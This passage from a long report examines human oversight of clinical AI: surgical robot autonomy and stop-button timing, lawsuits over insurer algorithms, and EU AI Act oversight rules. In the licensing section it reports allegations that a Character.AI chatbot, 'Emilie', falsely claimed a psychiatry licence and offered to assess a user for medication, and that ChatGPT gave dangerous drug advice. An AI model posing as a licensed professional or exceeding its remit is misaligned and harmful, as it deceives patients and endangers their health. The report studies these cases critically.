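| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing by itself | Not used |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Helps while the surgeon keeps continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out a set task that the surgeon starts | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional or supervised autonomy | Draws up a plan for this patient and carries it out once the surgeon accepts it | 3 |
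| 4 | High autonomy | Performs most of a procedure with little intervention | 0 |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates without a surgeon | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 milled bone, took prostate biopsies and harvested hair follicles. Manufacturers had submitted clinical testing data for all three, but for only 19 of the 49 robots overall. Most robots reached the market because their makers showed the robots were substantially equivalent to an existing device. Lee and colleagues worry about a chain of such comparisons, in which each robot is only slightly more independent than the one before but the final one is very different from the first.

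Their count stops in December 2023. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals in September 2026. Small functions have begun to run by themselves, though, such as a camera that follows the surgeon's work without anyone steering it.

Papers assign the same systems to different levels, so the levels are less exact than they look. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at level 1. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at level 4, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 3. *Surgery 4.0* also puts laser eye surgery at level 4. In that surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in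 a programmed sequence.

The dispute over bone-milling robots is about whether to grade their autonomy by who approved the plan or by who removed the bone, not about what the machines do. A law requiring a surgeon's control "above level 3" would therefore cover the same machine under one grading method but not the other.

Patients have accepted programmed cutting of this kind for years. It is less troubling than it sounds because bone does not change shape between the scan and the cut, so a surgeon who checks and approves the plan comes close to directing the result. The arrangement resembles the flu clinic's standing order, with a surgeon in the room in case something goes wrong. A gallbladder is soft and slippery, moves as the patient breathes, and may turn out to be stuck to other tissue, so the surgeon or the robot has to adjust the plan during the operation.

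### Gallbladders, rabbits and humanoids

The best-known attempt to hand that job to software is the Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy, or SRT-H, from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to control a da Vinci robot during the most delicate part of a gallbladder removal, in which the robot clips the duct and the artery that lead to the gallbladder, then cuts between the clips. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of this phase, divides it into 17 tasks.

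SRT-H consists of two models. The first, a planner, processes the latest camera frames every three seconds and writes an instruction in plain language, either the next task or a correction such as "move the right gripper away from me". The second turns the instruction into about two seconds of motion. The team trained both on roughly 18,000 demonstrations by people operating the robot on 34 pig gallbladders. Some demonstrations began with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, to teach the software to recover. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the clip applier heading for both tubes at once until the planner corrects it.

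The researchers then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had not seen. It finished all 17 tasks on each one without a surgeon stepping in. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a surgical nurse would.

Eight successes in eight attempts is a small sample. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Small error rates also add up over a long procedure. A robot that did each task correctly 99% of the time would complete all 17 only 84% of the time. The researchers had removed the organs from the pigs, so there was no bleeding or movement from breathing. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that SRT-H was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, although it moved more smoothly.

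Since then, researchers have tested machine-learning software on living animals. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) describes a robot that reached for a pig's bowel, grasped it and held it taut while a surgeon worked with a separate instrument.

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) went further and had software operate on live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits, and trained the software to repeat the operation with two robot arms. On four other rabbits, the surgeon placed the instruments and handed over control. The software removed the appendix in three, cutting by electrosurgery, which heats tissue with an electric current. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped an awkwardly positioned arm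 before the software could act, so the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

During these runs, the surgeon could take back control at any moment and told the software by keypress which phase the operation had reached: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, or cutting. The researchers had built a model to recognise the phase from the video, but its output matched the surgeon's input on only 24.6% of the control steps. The software could make the cut but could not reliably identify when to make it, so the surgeon decided. Nothing in the design guarantees that the surgeon will keep this role once the software can do it reliably.

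The robots that attracted the most attention in 2026 were much less independent. ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Surgie' the humanoid robot makes history with world-first live animal surgeries* (2026) reported that humanoid robots had "performed two surgeries in pigs", in a study that *Nature* published on 8 July. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports that a senior surgeon steered the humanoid from a console throughout both gallbladder removals. The team had no clip applier that fitted the robot, so people clipped the duct and artery with ordinary instruments. A second humanoid briefly held the camera and some tissue in the first operation, and human assistants did most of the rest.

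The humanoid robots can hold tools made for human hands, but their shape does not determine who is operating. In terms of human direction, they belong with the da Vinci at the bottom of the autonomy scale.

### One gallbladder at three levels

Suppose a surgeon is removing a patient's inflamed gallbladder. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which leads only to the gallbladder. Cutting the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, is among the worst errors in the operation. In this patient, inflammation has pulled the two ducts together, so they are easy to confuse.

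| | Surgeon moves the tool | Surgeon approves each step | Surgeon watches with a stop button |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she directs | Every movement | Which duct, and when to go on | Starting the procedure, and anything she could have stopped in time |
| Time to think before the cut | As long as she wants | As long as she wants | A few seconds at most |
| Time to stop a movement under way | None needed beyond stopping her hand | Seconds, after a warning | Seconds, without one |

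When the surgeon moves the tool, the machine adds only a short delay. On the humanoid robot, the delay between her hand's movement and the robot's was about 156 milliseconds, slightly more than the 150 that surgical engineers consider desirable. If she is unsure which duct she is looking at, she can stop for ten minutes and call a colleague, so a wrong cut would be her own act.

In the second version, the robot stops before each of the 17 tasks and displays its next action, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. The surgeon can take as long as she wants, so this is per-case review on a very small scale. She directs the choice of tube, while the software chooses the path and the exact spot.

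The surgeon's approval means something only if she looks at the tubes herself, because the label "left tube" already reflects the software's judgment about which tube is which. And if the robot has been right in the last thousand operations, a surgeon who has to approve 17 steps will probably start approving them by reflex, much like the telehealth doctor with her queue of renewals. It would be better to ask for her approval only four times, before the first clip on each tube and before each cut, when a mistake becomes hard to reverse and she has a reason to take the decision seriously.

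In the third version, the robot acts without the surgeon's prior approval. Suppose it takes four seconds to move the scissors to the common bile duct and close them, and for the first two seconds the movement looks the same as one towards the correct duct. If the surgeon then needs a second and a half to recognise the mistake and press the button, she has half a second to spare, provided that she was looking at the right part of the screen and did not hesitate.

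In each rabbit operation, the software was in control for between 14.7 and 34.2 seconds, and the electric current ran for between 3.0 and 4.6 seconds. A surgeon who took a second and a half to react to current in the wrong place would have stopped it after a third to a half of the burn. As a further safeguard, Yee and colleagues let the current flow only if the software requested it twice in a row with the jaws closed and an operator's interlock permitted it.

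A stop button therefore gives a surgeon control over slow mistakes but very little over fast ones. Axel Krieger, who worked on SRT-H, told Science Friday in *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that his team ran the robot "quite slow" so that they could intervene. If it sped up to match the surgeon's pace, the four-second window would shrink to under three. Hospitals will want faster operations, and each increase in speed would reduce the supervision that made the robot acceptable.

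Krieger says that the surgeon will always supervise, and that the robot is meant to help with a growing number of operations, including those late in the day when a surgeon is tired. Letting the robot do the tiring parts makes sense as a way to rest the surgeon's hands, but she must still watch a machine that is nearly always right and be ready to react within two seconds, which tired people do badly. She must also be able to finish by hand, as the team did with the fourth rabbit, and surgeons who mostly watch will get less practice at that.

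### The captain of the ship

Courts decided long ago who is liable for mistakes in the operating room that the surgeon did not make. In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), an intern put silver nitrate in a newborn's eyes and failed to rinse it out properly while the obstetrician was attending to the mother, and the child was left blind in one eye. Pennsylvania's supreme court let a jury decide whether the obstetrician was liable for the intern's carelessness, and compared a surgeon during an operation to the captain of a ship, who is in charge of everyone on board.

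The doctrine made practical sense when the law protected charitable hospitals from most lawsuits, because a patient injured by a nurse or an intern might otherwise have had nobody to sue who could pay damages. States later abolished that protection, and many courts dropped or narrowed the doctrine. The Texas supreme court rejected it in *Sparger v. Worley Hospital* (1977), a case about a sponge left inside a patient after the staff miscounted. It held that a surgeon is liable for a hospital nurse's mistake only if the surgeon had the right to control the details of that task. Some states kept the older rule, and a Colorado appeals court was still applying it in 2009.

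Neither version of the test was written for software, which is not an employee. If a court applied the Texas test by analogy and looked only at the right to control, it would hold the supervising surgeon liable for the bile duct injury, because a stop button gives her, at least on paper, the right to control the details. A court that asked whether she could have used the button would consider that she had only half a second to react. That question is fairer, and in answering it the court would also consider whoever set the robot's speed and decided that it need not pause before cutting, usually the manufacturer or a hospital that changed the settings.

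The FDA's description of robots as instruments under direct human control favours the manufacturer here. The description is accurate for the da Vinci, but if the agency also applied it to a robot that cuts by itself, the maker could cite it as evidence that the surgeon was operating.

### The da Vinci cases

Teleoperated robots have already produced lawsuits, and they show that patients have trouble even when nobody disputes who was in control.

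Roland Mracek had his prostate removed at Bryn Mawr Hospital in Pennsylvania in 2005. During the operation the da Vinci robot displayed error messages and the team could not get it working again, so the surgeon finished with ordinary laparoscopic instruments. Mracek blamed the breakdown for erectile dysfunction and lasting pain, and sued the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), a federal court ruled against him before trial because he had no expert witness to show that the robot was defective or that a defect had caused his injuries. A federal appeals court agreed the next year.

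A surgeon can explain why she did something, but to establish the machine's part in an injury, a patient needs an engineer and access to the machine's records. That burden will grow with software that chooses its own movements. If the robot in the gallbladder operation cut the wrong duct, the patient would need to know what the planner had instructed and whether the surgeon saw that instruction. SRT-H's planner gives its instructions in plain words, which would help if someone kept a record of them.

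*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) concerned the surgeon's training. In 2008 a Washington urologist used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. It was the surgeon's first operation with the robot without an experienced colleague supervising. Intuitive advised new users to start with simple cases and avoid obese patients. Taylor was obese and had previously had abdominal surgery. He suffered serious complications and died four years later. His widow settled with the doctors and the hospital, and a jury found for Intuitive.

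The state's supreme court threw out that verdict. Manufacturers normally satisfy their duty to warn by warning the doctor, but the court held that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. The court thus recognised that some of the control over an operation lies outside the operating room. A surgeon can direct every movement of an instrument without being qualified to use it, and only the hospital can stop her beforehand. The same reasoning would apply to a robot that needs supervision, because somebody has to decide who is fit to supervise it and for how many hours at a stretch.

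### When the software shows the surgeon where she is

The lawsuits over sinus surgery involve a navigation system rather than a robot. Sinus surgeons operate through the nose, close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, and often use such a system to see the position of their instruments on a scan of the patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to its TruDi navigation system in 2021. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and injuries since then, compared with eight in the roughly three years before.

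Those reports do not establish that the AI was at fault. The FDA warns that reports about surgical devices can be incomplete, duplicated or wrong, and that a report does not necessarily mean the device was defective. The number of operations may also have grown.

Two of the patients had strokes after surgeons injured a carotid artery. Both sued in Texas, alleging that the system misled the surgeons about where their instruments were. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused the injuries. Both suits were unresolved when Reuters reported on them.

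If the allegations are true, these surgeons had complete control of their hands but were wrong about where their hands were. Every scale of surgical autonomy would put such an operation at or near the lowest level, because the scales measure who makes the decisions and movements, on the assumption that the surgeon's view of the patient is accurate. The defence will presumably argue that a careful surgeon knows the anatomy and does not rely on a screen. That is a fair argument against a surgeon who ignored bleeding or an unfamiliar landmark, but it is weaker when the sinus is scarred or inflamed, because the landmarks are then hard to see and the hospital bought the system for that reason.

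## What courts count as a decision by a doctor

Few American courts have ruled on clinical AI, and most of those rulings decide only whether a lawsuit may go ahead. Courts have come closest to a test of human direction in lawsuits by patients against their health insurers. Some insurers had promised in writing that a doctor would decide whether care was necessary, so judges have had to work out what that promise means when software does most of the review.

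### Cigna's medical directors

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, after it refused to pay for care such as an ultrasound. They blamed the refusals on a system called PxDx. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that PxDx picked out requests that did not meet preset criteria, and that Cigna's doctors then refused them in batches without opening the patients' files. It also alleges that the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

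According to the patients, Cigna's policies say that decisions on medical necessity are made "by a Medical Director". Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because, on the patients' own account, doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (31 March 2025). He held that even if Cigna had discretion to interpret its own plan, it could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He compared this to reading a disability policy so literally that it would pay only people who were practically unconscious.

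At this stage a judge takes the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling means that a click is not a decision if events happened as they allege. Drozd did not have to say how much more a medical director must do. Opening the file or reading a summary for a minute might be enough. The telehealth doctor's 18 seconds are 15 times what Cigna's doctors allegedly spent, and the ruling does not settle whether they would be enough.

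The patients lost a good deal too. Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits, because none of them had identified the plan terms that covered their care. According to the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), two claims survived:

- Three of the six patients may argue that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law that governs most employers' health plans.
- Two of those three may also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. They rely on a state statute that requires a licensed physician, competent in the clinical issues, to make refusals based on medical necessity.

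Drozd accepted that a court could order Cigna to change how it handles claims. The patients may therefore win a ruling that Cigna's doctors must actually decide claims, without winning payment for their care. A doctor who read the file properly might still refuse the same ultrasound.

The other three patients, including Kisting-Leung, could not show that Cigna had used PxDx on their claims. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal came with a particular letter, and none of the three had received one. They suspected that Cigna often hid its use of the system but had no evidence. Randall Rentsch did receive a letter mentioning PxDx in 2016. It helped make two of his three claims too late, although he says he learned what the system did only from a 2023 ProPublica article. Patients who want to challenge a decision as not really a doctor's need to know how it was made, and they will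 seldom find out in time.

Cigna (2025) has since denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In August 2026 the two sides agreed to drop one of the three remaining patients from the case (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026). Only one of the two who are left has the California claim. The next major ruling will be on class certification, which determines whether those two may sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The parties proposed to finish their written arguments on that in March 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). Another proposed class action over PxDx, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

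### UnitedHealth and the price of a doctor's review

The second insurance case concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare cover. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. According to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker, the complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used AI to make coverage decisions while ignoring what patients' own clinicians had determined. UnitedHealth has maintained that the program is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

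Judge John Tunheim let some of the claims proceed on 13 February 2025 (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). Federal Medicare law overrides most state-law claims that patients could otherwise bring against these plans, and it defeated most of the claims here. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that physicians and clinical staff made coverage decisions, and a court can decide whether a company did what it said it would without ruling on what Medicare should cover.

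The patients have since based a theory of damages on that promise. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they argue that their premiums paid for a review process that UnitedHealth replaced with nH Predict, and that they would not have paid as much had they known. On this theory, their loss is the difference in price between insurance with review by a doctor and insurance without it. That difference may be small for each member and hard to estimate, since nobody sells the two kinds of policy side by side. But the theory suits a class action, because if every member received much the same promise, the court need not decide whether each patient needed more time in a nursing home.

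The document also shows UnitedHealth trying to add a late defence, apparently the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from challenging a regulator-accepted price in court. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) followed on 4 September.

The patients suing UnitedHealth have a harder case to prove than those suing Cigna. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a refusal has plainly not considered it, but UnitedHealth's reviewers may have spent real time on each patient and still followed the program's estimate. To show that the program made the decisions, the patients would need to know how often reviewers departed from its estimates and what happened to the reviewers who did. Some of that evidence may come from documents about nH Predict, which the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over in March 2026, according to Health Law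 Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026). An *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota then gave the patients until 14 September to disclose their experts for class certification. A similar suit against Humana in Kentucky had also not reached class certification as of July, judging by a *Scheduling Order* (2026) in the case.

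### Why the test does not carry over to treatment

In the Cigna ruling, the judge considered who had made the decision instead of relying on the signature. But the ruling is limited as a legal test of human direction because he was interpreting a promise that Cigna had chosen to make. An insurer can rewrite such a promise so that members agree to automated refusals. Only a statute can prevent this, such as the California law the patients rely on or the newer state laws that bar insurers from letting software refuse requests on its own.

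Doctors and hospitals rarely promise in writing who will make each treatment decision, so a patient who believes software made the decision would normally have to sue for malpractice. If the software chose the right drug, she has no injury and so no claim, however little her doctor did. But the patients suing Cigna for breach of its ERISA duties do not have to prove that a refusal of coverage was medically wrong.

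When a clinician approves software output without really reviewing it, the patient therefore has weaker legal grounds to challenge the approval in treatment than in insurance review, even though it is more dangerous in treatment. An insurer's reviewer is usually the second clinician to consider a request, since the patient's own doctor has already recommended the care. In treatment, the clinician who approves the output may be the only one involved.

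The ruling might still matter in other cases, partly through its effect on advertising. If the telehealth company's website promises that "a doctor reviews every request", patients could argue that 18 seconds with a summary is not the review they paid for. That argument would rest on contract or consumer law, and patients would not need to show a bad medical outcome.

The other is the judge's way of reading words. Some medical statutes specify both a person and an act. The mammography law, for example, calls for a physician to interpret the images. A court that followed Drozd's approach could hold that a radiologist who only glances at a mammogram has not interpreted it. The approach would have much less effect under California's AB 1979, which protects only a professional's ability to exercise judgment.

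### Carrying out criteria or taking part in the decision

Cigna's denial that PxDx is an "algorithm" points to a real distinction, which a court has drawn most clearly in an employment case.

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants, and was rejected each time. He sued Workday for discrimination. Workday argued that it only supplied the software and that the employers did the hiring. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley's main claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, unlike a program that only filters applicants by an employer's own criteria.

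The judge did not require the software to make the final decision, and it did not matter that employers could in principle have overruled it. The useful point for clinical AI is that a program can take part in a decision even if a human remains formally in charge.

PxDx, as the patients describe it, is a simpler tool. It compared requests with preset criteria, so the people who wrote the criteria did much of the deciding. Cigna's own wording still counts against the company unless a medical director wrote the criteria and a court accepts that a "determination" can be made in advance, as it is under a standing order. Drozd's ruling did not address that possibility. nH Predict, which produces its own estimate for each patient, looks more like Workday's software.

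The same distinction separates UpDoc's insulin software from the diabetic eye exam, and a court would probably attribute the software's decisions to a doctor much more readily than the exam's.

Mobley's case cannot settle a medical one, though. The judge was applying discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents, to decide whether Workday could be liable alongside its customers. The medical equivalent would be a patient's claim against a developer, not a finding that the doctor had failed to direct the software. A simpler program is also not necessarily safer, since a crude rule can refuse or harm many people.

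### A chatbot that claimed a medical licence

Licensing boards can act even when no one has broken a promise or injured a patient. On 1 May 2026 the Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI platform lets people create and talk to invented characters. The facts come from the board's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

A state investigator searched the platform for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He said he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and a Pennsylvania licence,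 and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act makes it unlawful for anyone to "practice, or attempt to offer to practice" medicine without a licence. It also forbids unlicensed people to present themselves as authorised to practise, for example by using a doctor's title. The board's central allegation combines the two, accusing the company of practising medicine unlawfully by letting a character talk to the public "while the character holds itself out as a licensed medical doctor". According to National Law Review's *'Emilie' Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026), the board wants the court to order the company to stop. The Act lets the board seek such an order without showing that anyone was harmed.

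By suing the company rather than the chatbot, the board largely avoids the question of whether software can be a "person" who practises. It still has to show that the company is responsible for what one of more than 18 million user-created characters told an investigator. The Hastings Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* stresses how odd it is to apply such a law to a "practitioner" who is not human.

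Posing as a doctor and practising without a doctor's direction are separate wrongs, and a chatbot can commit either one without the other:

| Chatbot | Poses as a licensed doctor? | Practises without a clinician's direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Emilie, as alleged | Yes | Arguably, by offering to assess a patient for medication |
| Emilie, if a psychiatrist approved every reply | Yes | Probably not |
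| One that calls itself software, then diagnoses depression and chooses a drug | No | Yes, if the law treats that as practice |
| One that calls itself software and explains what depression is | No | No |

Pennsylvania has chosen the easier case, because the record shows whether Emilie claimed a licence and no expert is needed to establish that the number was false. The company's best defence is probably that its platform is for fiction. An actor who plays a doctor on stage does not need a licence, and TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* notes that the company promotes its characters for storytelling and gaming. That defence is weaker when a user describes his own symptoms and asks whether the doctor is licensed in his state.

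If the board wins on these facts, the ruling will establish that a company must not let its chatbot pose as a doctor. The company could comply by blocking such claims and still let the software discuss symptoms and drugs. The Pennsylvania court can decide Emilie's case without answering the question that matters for human direction, which the third chatbot in the table raises. Jordan Cohen, a health lawyer quoted by TechTarget, saw no reason why other regulators would not bring similar claims if Pennsylvania succeeds. The suit was still pending on 18 August 2026 (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026).

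### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance, but none for practising medicine without a licence.

Health advice is a small part of Florida's long complaint against OpenAI, which also covers suicide, violence and children's data. Florida alleges that OpenAI promotes ChatGPT for managing health although it is unreliable. It cites a randomised study in which members of the public who consulted AI models identified medical conditions no better than those who did not. Two people in the study described similar symptoms of a brain bleed, and the AI told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care. Florida also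 cites the 2025 death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager whose parents allege that ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax.

These are allegations, and OpenAI may contest how far its product caused any of the harm. To accuse OpenAI of unlicensed practice, Florida would have had to persuade a court that answering a stranger's question about symptoms is practising medicine, a definition that could also cover medical websites and perhaps relatives who give advice. Consumer law avoids this problem because the state has to show only that OpenAI misled people or sold something dangerous. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

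The disadvantage of this approach is that it doesn't require a clinician. If Florida wins, OpenAI might have to change its advertising, add warnings or redesign ChatGPT, but people would still ask it about symptoms such as headaches. That may be a reasonable outcome for a general-purpose chatbot. A state that wants a human to make the decision has to require that by statute, as Illinois did for therapy.

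Florida's claims for defective design and failure to warn also depend on ChatGPT being a product, which is not obvious when the harm comes from words. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let similar claims against Character Technologies proceed, treating its app as a product to the extent that the alleged defects were in its design and not in the ideas its characters expressed. ChatGPT's advice about kratom could be argued to be either a design defect or an expression of ideas.

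### When warning the doctor is enough

In its failure-to-warn count, Florida accuses OpenAI of not telling users about ChatGPT's dangers. A company that makes a prescription drug or device can usually defend against such a claim by showing that it adequately warned the prescribing doctor. This is called the learned-intermediary rule because the doctor stands between the maker and the patient. A federal appeals court used the phrase "learned intermediary" in a drug case in 1966, and nearly every state now follows some version of the rule.

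Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug maker can warn the doctor instead of the patient. Judges justify the rule by the doctor's role: the doctor knows the patient, weighs the risks and benefits for that person, and decides what to tell them. The patient also cannot get the drug without the doctor. When no doctor plays this role, the justification no longer holds, and some courts have refused to apply the rule.

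The leading example is *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968). Glynn Davis took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in Montana and became paralysed. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to make sure warnings reached the people taking the vaccine, because nobody had weighed the risks for each person as a doctor would before prescribing.

That clinic was much like the college flu clinic. In 1986, Congress relieved makers of the main vaccines of the duty to warn patients directly. It also set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines and required clinics to hand out federal information sheets, which is why the nurse gives one to each student. So no doctor decides for each patient at the flu clinic, but the sheet substitutes for a doctor's warning and the fund provides another source of compensation. A software company that cites standing orders as precedent has neither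 a substitute warning nor another source of compensation unless a legislature provides them.

Courts disagree on whether the rule applies when a company advertises directly to patients. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's supreme court held that a company that advertised a contraceptive implant directly to women could not rely on the rule to avoid warning them. The Texas supreme court declined to adopt that exception in a 2012 case.

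The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of product liability law, a summary that judges often follow, gives a more general exception. The maker must warn the patient directly if it has reason to know that health care providers "will not be in a position to reduce the risks of harm". This exception fits nominal review, because a developer that designs a screen for 200 approvals an hour has reason to know that the doctor using it cannot act on a warning.

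Without that exception, a doctor's inattention could protect the developer from liability in two ways. The developer would meet its duty by warning the doctor, even if she ignored the warning. If the patient argued that the warning was inadequate, many courts would require proof that a better one would have changed the doctor's decision, which is difficult to show if she approved everything without reading.

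The rule fits some clinical AI well. A radiologist who reads the scan herself can use a warning that the software often misses small bleeds. The rule only partly fits the diabetic eye exam. The doctor who orders the exam can act on a warning not to screen patients with floaters, but if she reads on the label that the software misses about one case in eight, she can only tell the patient. Washington's supreme court recognised a duty to warn hospitals in the da Vinci case, and by the same logic that duty could extend to warning a clinic that sets a doctor's pace.

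The learned intermediary rule would be hard to defend for Doctronic's later phases, because the physician named on the prescription is not required to have any contact with the patient. The rule does not apply to ChatGPT, so OpenAI has to warn users itself. A notice advising users to check with a doctor does not supply a learned intermediary, and a user whom the chatbot has told to lie down in a dark room has little reason to see a doctor.

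## What other countries require of the human in charge

The judge in the Cigna case had to take the standard for human involvement from the insurer's own promise. European judges can look for one in legislation, and regulators in several other countries have stated in writing what the human must do. Few of these rules apply only to medicine, and some of those that do are a single sentence long.

### The overseer in the EU's AI Act

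The European Union's AI Act gives the most detailed account of what a human supervisor must be able to do. These requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most clinical AI that counts as a medical device and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. EU device law has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a clinician can check, so more decision support counts as high-risk.

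According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" what it produces
- interrupt it, through a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state"

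This covers three of the five conditions for real direction but doesn't mention time or protection from penalties. A separate article requires the hospital or other user to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court could read "support" to include enough minutes per case, but no court has yet had a case that raised the question.

The overseer must be "enabled" to do these things, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". Like California's AB 1979, the law protects an ability but includes no check on whether anyone uses it. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Generally, nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The article doesn't require this kind of case-by-case review for clinical AI.

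A hospital could therefore probably comply with Article 14 without a clinician checking each result. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, show how oversight can be divided into layers. In their example, software looks for bleeding on head CT scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in accuracy. Neither overseer needs to meet a patient. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, whereas Article 14 also aims to reduce risk but sets no measure of success.

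The stop button is harder to provide in surgery than the wording suggests. If a robot freezes with a clip half closed on an artery, the patient isn't safe until a surgeon finishes closing the clip. For such a machine, a "safe state" presumably includes a person who can take over at once.

### When Article 14 reaches medical devices

None of this binds the makers of medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, mainly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management. Nobody has yet set out in detail how a maker can show that the people overseeing its device are able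 to do so.

Makers of emergency triage software may have less time to comply. The Act lists emergency triage separately among its high-risk uses, and the rules for that list start on 2 December 2027. A triage tool that is also a medical device appears to fall under both this date and the later one for medical devices, so its maker would be unwise to count on the later date.

If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the start date, it may keep selling that model indefinitely without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, though it isn't obvious whether that includes those used in public hospitals. A company with a product ready in July 2028 therefore has a reason to launch it quickly and then avoid significant design changes, which is a strange incentive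 for software that ought to improve.

Article 14 may also never apply to devices in its present form. The European Union's amending law lets the Commission limit certain requirements, including human oversight, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. It would have trouble limiting the oversight requirement, however, because the device regulation has no comparable article.

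The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is the larger threat, because it would revise device law and change the list that ties it to the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that device rules would become the primary framework. The 2026 amendments already made a similar change for machinery. Article 14 no longer applies directly to machines, and the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028. If legislators treat medical devices the same way, what the overseer must be able to do will depend on rules that haven't been written yet.

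Hospitals and other organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The 2026 amendments softened this duty, which previously required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of understanding as far as they could. The amendments also added that organisations need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

### A score that counts as a decision

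The EU's older data-protection rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might hope to avoid the rule by having a person take the last step.

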